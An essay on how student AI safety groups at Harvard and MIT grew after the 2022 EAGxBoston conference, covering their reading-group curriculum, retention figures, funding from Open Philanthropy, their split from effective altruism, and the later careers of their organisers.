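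These probabilities, which date from April 2021, multiply to about 5%. By the time of the lecture, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warned that dividing an argument into many steps can make the final estimate too low, because people hesitate to be confident about any one step.

One listener asked why anyone should trust a speaker who had not worked on AI. Carlsmith replied that the basic worry did not depend much on technical details, and that other speakers in the series did technical work. He ended by saying that the field had plenty of room for talented people and inviting the audience to contact him. Georgia Tech's EA group planned its own weekly events around the series, so the series' audience was not limited to Harvard.

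At MIT, students had started an unofficial AI safety club with talks and a reading group on interpretability. At Harvard, Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST). *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, published on 30 June, dates the group's start to about three months earlier, very close to the weekend of the conference. But the organisers had already spent a full semester telling students about existential risk. They had run reading groups, held weekly dinners and handed out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject. They credited much of HAIST's success to this work, because it had given them people to invite.

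The organisers emailed students they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The group met for two hours on Mondays, with dinner, and spent about half the time silently reading research together. By the end of June it had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. This is weak evidence of the group's influence, because considering such a career was roughly the condition for joining.

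### The AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum

The groups taught beginners using AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo first put together in 2021. In the usual version, four to six participants and a facilitator met for 90 minutes a week for seven or eight weeks. Participants did about two and a half hours of reading and exercises before each meeting.

The course started with the basics of machine learning and the case for worrying about AGI. It then covered research on making AI systems safe, such as reward modelling (training a model to predict which behaviour people would approve of) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check). It ended with careers. At least nine university groups, including those at Harvard and MIT, ran the course in spring 2022.

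For that autumn, Sam Marks adapted it into ten weekly two-hour meetings, with all the reading done in the room. The organisers thought this greatly improved the discussions. If a reading wasn't working for the groups that met early in the week, they replaced it for the later groups. They regretted the order of the topics, though. Many participants liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had dropped out.

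### The first large intake

At the start of autumn 2022, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read papers. Three months later, HAIST and its new counterpart, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), had received over 230 applications for the introductory course and enrolled about 130 people in 13 groups, whose facilitators all had experience in AI safety research. About 60 participants were still attending when the organisers reviewed the semester.

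The groups had enrolled about 57% of applicants and kept about 46% of those enrolled. Final retention may have been lower, because the course was probably still running. Two smaller AI governance groups kept 14 of 15 participants. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative had similar retention in 2025–26, keeping 50% in its technical course and 85% in its policy course, so losing half the participants seems to be normal for a technical course.

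Dropout was significantly higher at MIT, but the organisers gave no separate figures. If each university had half the participants and Harvard kept 60% of its half, MIT would have kept about a third of its own. The organisers suspected that MAIA had started too late in the semester, that fewer friends had joined together and that MIT students might dislike reading groups. MAIA also had to meet in scattered classrooms, while HAIST had an office in Harvard Square.

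The two groups held retreats for a total of 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Several participants at each retreat said they were now significantly more likely to work on AI safety. Like the closing survey in Boston, these answers are weak evidence of what people did later. The groups also paired 20 students with research mentors, but most of the students did little research because the programme only started in late October.

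More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on this work, and several gave it most of their time. In December 2022 Davies and three others, including Kuhan Jeyapragasan and Trevor Levin, who had organised the retreats, announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an organisation with paid staff that would support the student groups. Its first projects included a winter bootcamp in machine learning for students interested in AI safety.

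It later became the channel for much of the groups' funding. Open Philanthropy gave it $284,629 for bootcamps and a student research programme, $612,470 for MAIA's running costs and office, and $151,678 for HAIST's office. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) lists another $1.17 million for the running costs of both groups. The grants total about $2.2 million, more than four times the cost of the conference.

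### A conference or a reading group

EAGxBoston was an effective altruism event where students might take an interest in AI safety as one of several causes. HAIST and MAIA instead presented AI safety mainly as a set of unusual and interesting technical problems that were also extremely important. Students with no interest in effective altruism could easily join. The groups advertised on the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics courses, and asked well-connected students to message their friends.

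Someone who finished the course would have spent about 20 hours with the same small group and a facilitator who knew the research, whereas a typical one-on-one at the conference lasted half an hour. The conference could offer a much wider choice of people to meet, which also mattered for AI safety because newer students often told the organisers that talking to professionals had been highly important in getting them more involved. HAIST and MAIA combined the two approaches by arranging such conversations through retreats and question-and-answer sessions.

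Some evidence suggests that AI safety groups reach students whom EA groups miss. An organiser at Georgia Tech reported in 2022 that about 30 of the 33 participants in a spring course there had not been involved with the EA group, and that about 15 now planned to work in AI safety. But the EA group was less than a year old, so most computer science students had had little chance to join it. The 15 had also only stated a plan, and might not have found or even applied for a job.

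Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* gives a more direct example from Stanford. Emails about an AI speaker brought many new people to the EA group's dinners, including some who had already heard of the group's introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt the group had become only about AI. Stanford's organisers responded in spring 2022 by starting a separate AI safety group, partly modelled on plans at Harvard and Georgia Tech.

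HAIST's early success is harder to interpret. A commenter who had previously recommended presenting AI safety as an interesting problem wondered whether this approach had worked at Harvard only because the students had already heard about existential risk. The autumn intake is better evidence for the technical approach, since most of the 230 applicants had probably not attended the earlier dinners and reading groups.

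The Georgia Tech organiser advised other groups to leave "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their publicity so as to look more mainstream. A student could then join without knowing what the organisers were most worried about. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 summary of organisers' opinions, suggests that attitudes had changed. It reports a poll in which organisers agreed, by 9 votes to 0.5, that advertising should mention catastrophic risks. They still rejected, by 8 to 3.5, being as truthful as possible even when that meant sounding full of doom. MAIA now introduces itself as a club for people worried about human extinction due to AI.

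### Would there be enough jobs?

In 2022 a critic on the EA Forum argued that university organisers should not turn their groups into AI safety groups, because fewer than 1% of the members would be able to get jobs in the field. Recent technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood had attracted about 100 applicants per place, most of them underqualified. The critic thought that a community would be hard to sustain when so few members could get jobs, and that much of the organisers' time would be wasted. The critic preferred recruitment aimed at these jobs, with online courses and workshops shared between universities.

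The Georgia Tech organiser replied that the advertisements had few firm requirements, so a low success rate was no reason for a capable student to give up. General AI clubs were popular even though good AI jobs were also hard to get. Another commenter pointed out that strict requirements would also have drawbacks, since at least three leaders in AI safety had either never started or never finished an undergraduate degree.

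The 1% figure was a poor estimate because it describes applicants to particular jobs, while students can apply to many employers and improve their skills between attempts. In 2025–26, Georgia Tech's group accepted about 170 people onto its courses and reported that more than 15 members had entered paid fellowships or full-time roles. That would be about 9%, although some of those members may have joined in earlier years, some of the positions were temporary, and the organisers called the year an outlier.

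The critic had stronger evidence about wasted effort. Of about 40 people in Georgia Tech's more demanding skills programme, only two were still working with the group, which has since closed the programme. The group's organisers now advise others to concentrate on a few exceptional people. They also noticed that almost everyone likely to work in AI safety long-term had shown an interest early. If so, some of these people might have found the field without a group, and the placements overstate how much difference the group made.

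### People involved in both the conference and the groups

Two members of the conference's core team helped HAIST directly. Kaleem Ahmid helped significantly to open the group's office in autumn 2022. Juan Gil provided funding, and HAIST's announcement in June thanked him and an organisation called Worldline for it. Open Philanthropy also gave Gil $24,745 to distribute books about effective altruism at Harvard and MIT. HAIST's organisers had handed out books too, but it is unknown whether Gil's grant paid for them.

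The conference had other links to Harvard's EA group, which shared members with HAIST. Joshua Greene, who spoke at the conference, was the group's faculty adviser. Marka Ellertson, who designed the conference T-shirt, was the group's president by that September.

Two of the conference volunteers have the same names as people who work in AI safety. Tzu Kit Chan has helped to start or mentor more than 50 university groups and advises the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to found new ones. Manifund, a funding platform, lists Lauren Mangla as chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. The names are unusual enough that these are probably the same people, but neither is known to have become interested in AI safety at the conference.

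These links show that the same circle of people supported the conference and the AI safety groups, but not that anyone joined HAIST or MAIA because of the conference. When the organisers explained their early success in some detail, they credited dinners, mailing lists, friends and personal invitations, and never mentioned EAGxBoston. They did see a use for such conferences once the groups existed. That December, while the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative was looking for staff, they invited people to meet them at EAGxBerkeley.

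### After the collapse of FTX

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company, collapsed in November 2022, near the end of HAIST and MAIA's first large semester. Judging by the published grants, the groups did not depend on his money. Their main funder was Open Philanthropy, whose money came largely from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy had given CEA $250,000 to rent and refurbish HAIST's office for a year. It had also given Pollack $75,000 to organise effective altruism at Harvard, and she spent about $14,000 of this on HAIST with Open Philanthropy's approval.

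A much larger effective altruism project in Harvard Square failed. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $8.9 million for CEA to lease an office there for five years. CEA signed the lease, but Open Philanthropy then put the grant under review and CEA tried to sublet the space. Neither organisation explained what had happened when The Harvard Crimson asked, so any connection with FTX is a guess.

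The collapse embarrassed the movement, yet in spring 2023 The Harvard Crimson described its profile as still rising. About 40 people had taken Harvard EA's introductory fellowship the previous autumn. Zazie Huml, a board member of the group, had at first felt out of place because it seemed interested only in AI and longtermism. HAIST by then described itself as separate from effective altruism, though it shared members and funders with the movement. A second Crimson article reported that HAIST had 35 student members from Harvard and MIT, with about 50 more students in its fellowship.

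This separation began before FTX collapsed, since HAIST and the Stanford group had already been founded. Levin, who was also co-president of Harvard's university-wide EA group, had already advised against putting "EA" in the name of the planned office, because an expensive address might lead to accusations of hypocrisy. By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups worldwide, up from 16 in mid-2022. Many had started inside EA groups and become more independent. Organisers who wanted distance feared that effective altruism's reputation would put off students interested in AI. Others valued the shared organisers and the motivation that effective altruism gave people. In the 2024 poll, organisers voted 9 to 3.5 against holding joint social or working sessions with EA groups.

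Funding became separate too. Open Philanthropy handed its support for most university AI safety groups to Kairos, which was founded in 2024 to bring people into the field. Kairos also mentors organisers through its Pathfinder programme, which has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. According to Kairos (2026), it has since raised two years of funding, totalling $50 million, from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

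### Is there time to train undergraduates?

In early 2025 a guide for organisers argued that groups should favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. The guide predicted that AI would soon take over most remote work, possibly including AI safety research, so an undergraduate who needed longer to train might arrive too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster quoted in the guide, gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2027.

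A commenter doubted that graduate students would contribute sooner, because people with little experience had often done some of the best AI safety work. The organisers polled in 2024 said graduate students were also harder to recruit. An organiser at the University of Chicago thought a complete beginner would need at least three years to reach a good research organisation. But student groups could achieve more if powerful AI took longer to arrive, so it made sense for them to plan for that case. The students who felt the most urgency tended to leave university anyway, as three had done at Chicago.

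Kairos had shared the worry about undergraduates but changed its mind. It originally expected its most promising participants to take one to three years to have an impact, but now expects five to nine months, so it has increased its support for university groups. The new estimate applies only to perhaps the top 10% of participants in its research programme and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos attributes much of the change to people taking bigger risks, such as dropping out of university. A student who takes such a risk and then fails to find work could end up much worse off.

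### Where the early organisers went

Davies now leads the red-teaming group at the UK AI Security Institute, which tries to defeat the safeguards on advanced AI models so that developers can improve them. He is also working on a doctorate at Oxford, according to his profile at MATS, the research training programme formerly called SERI MATS. Gil leads the MATS team that selects fellows and mentors.

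Nikola Jurković was president of Harvard's undergraduate EA group in 2023 and later became deputy director of HAIST, by then renamed the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). AISST (2024) reports that he spent part of that summer interning at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. By 2023, Stephen Casper, the main author of the Arete Fellowship's curriculum, was a graduate student at MIT and a member of HAIST.

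The groups have become a regular part of student life at both universities. MAIA has hundreds of members, and AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* has typically had over a hundred applicants a semester and accepts about half. But the people with the best-known careers were organisers, who were unusually committed from the start. Nobody has published what the roughly 130 people who enrolled in the first large course went on to do, or how many of them had been at the conference.
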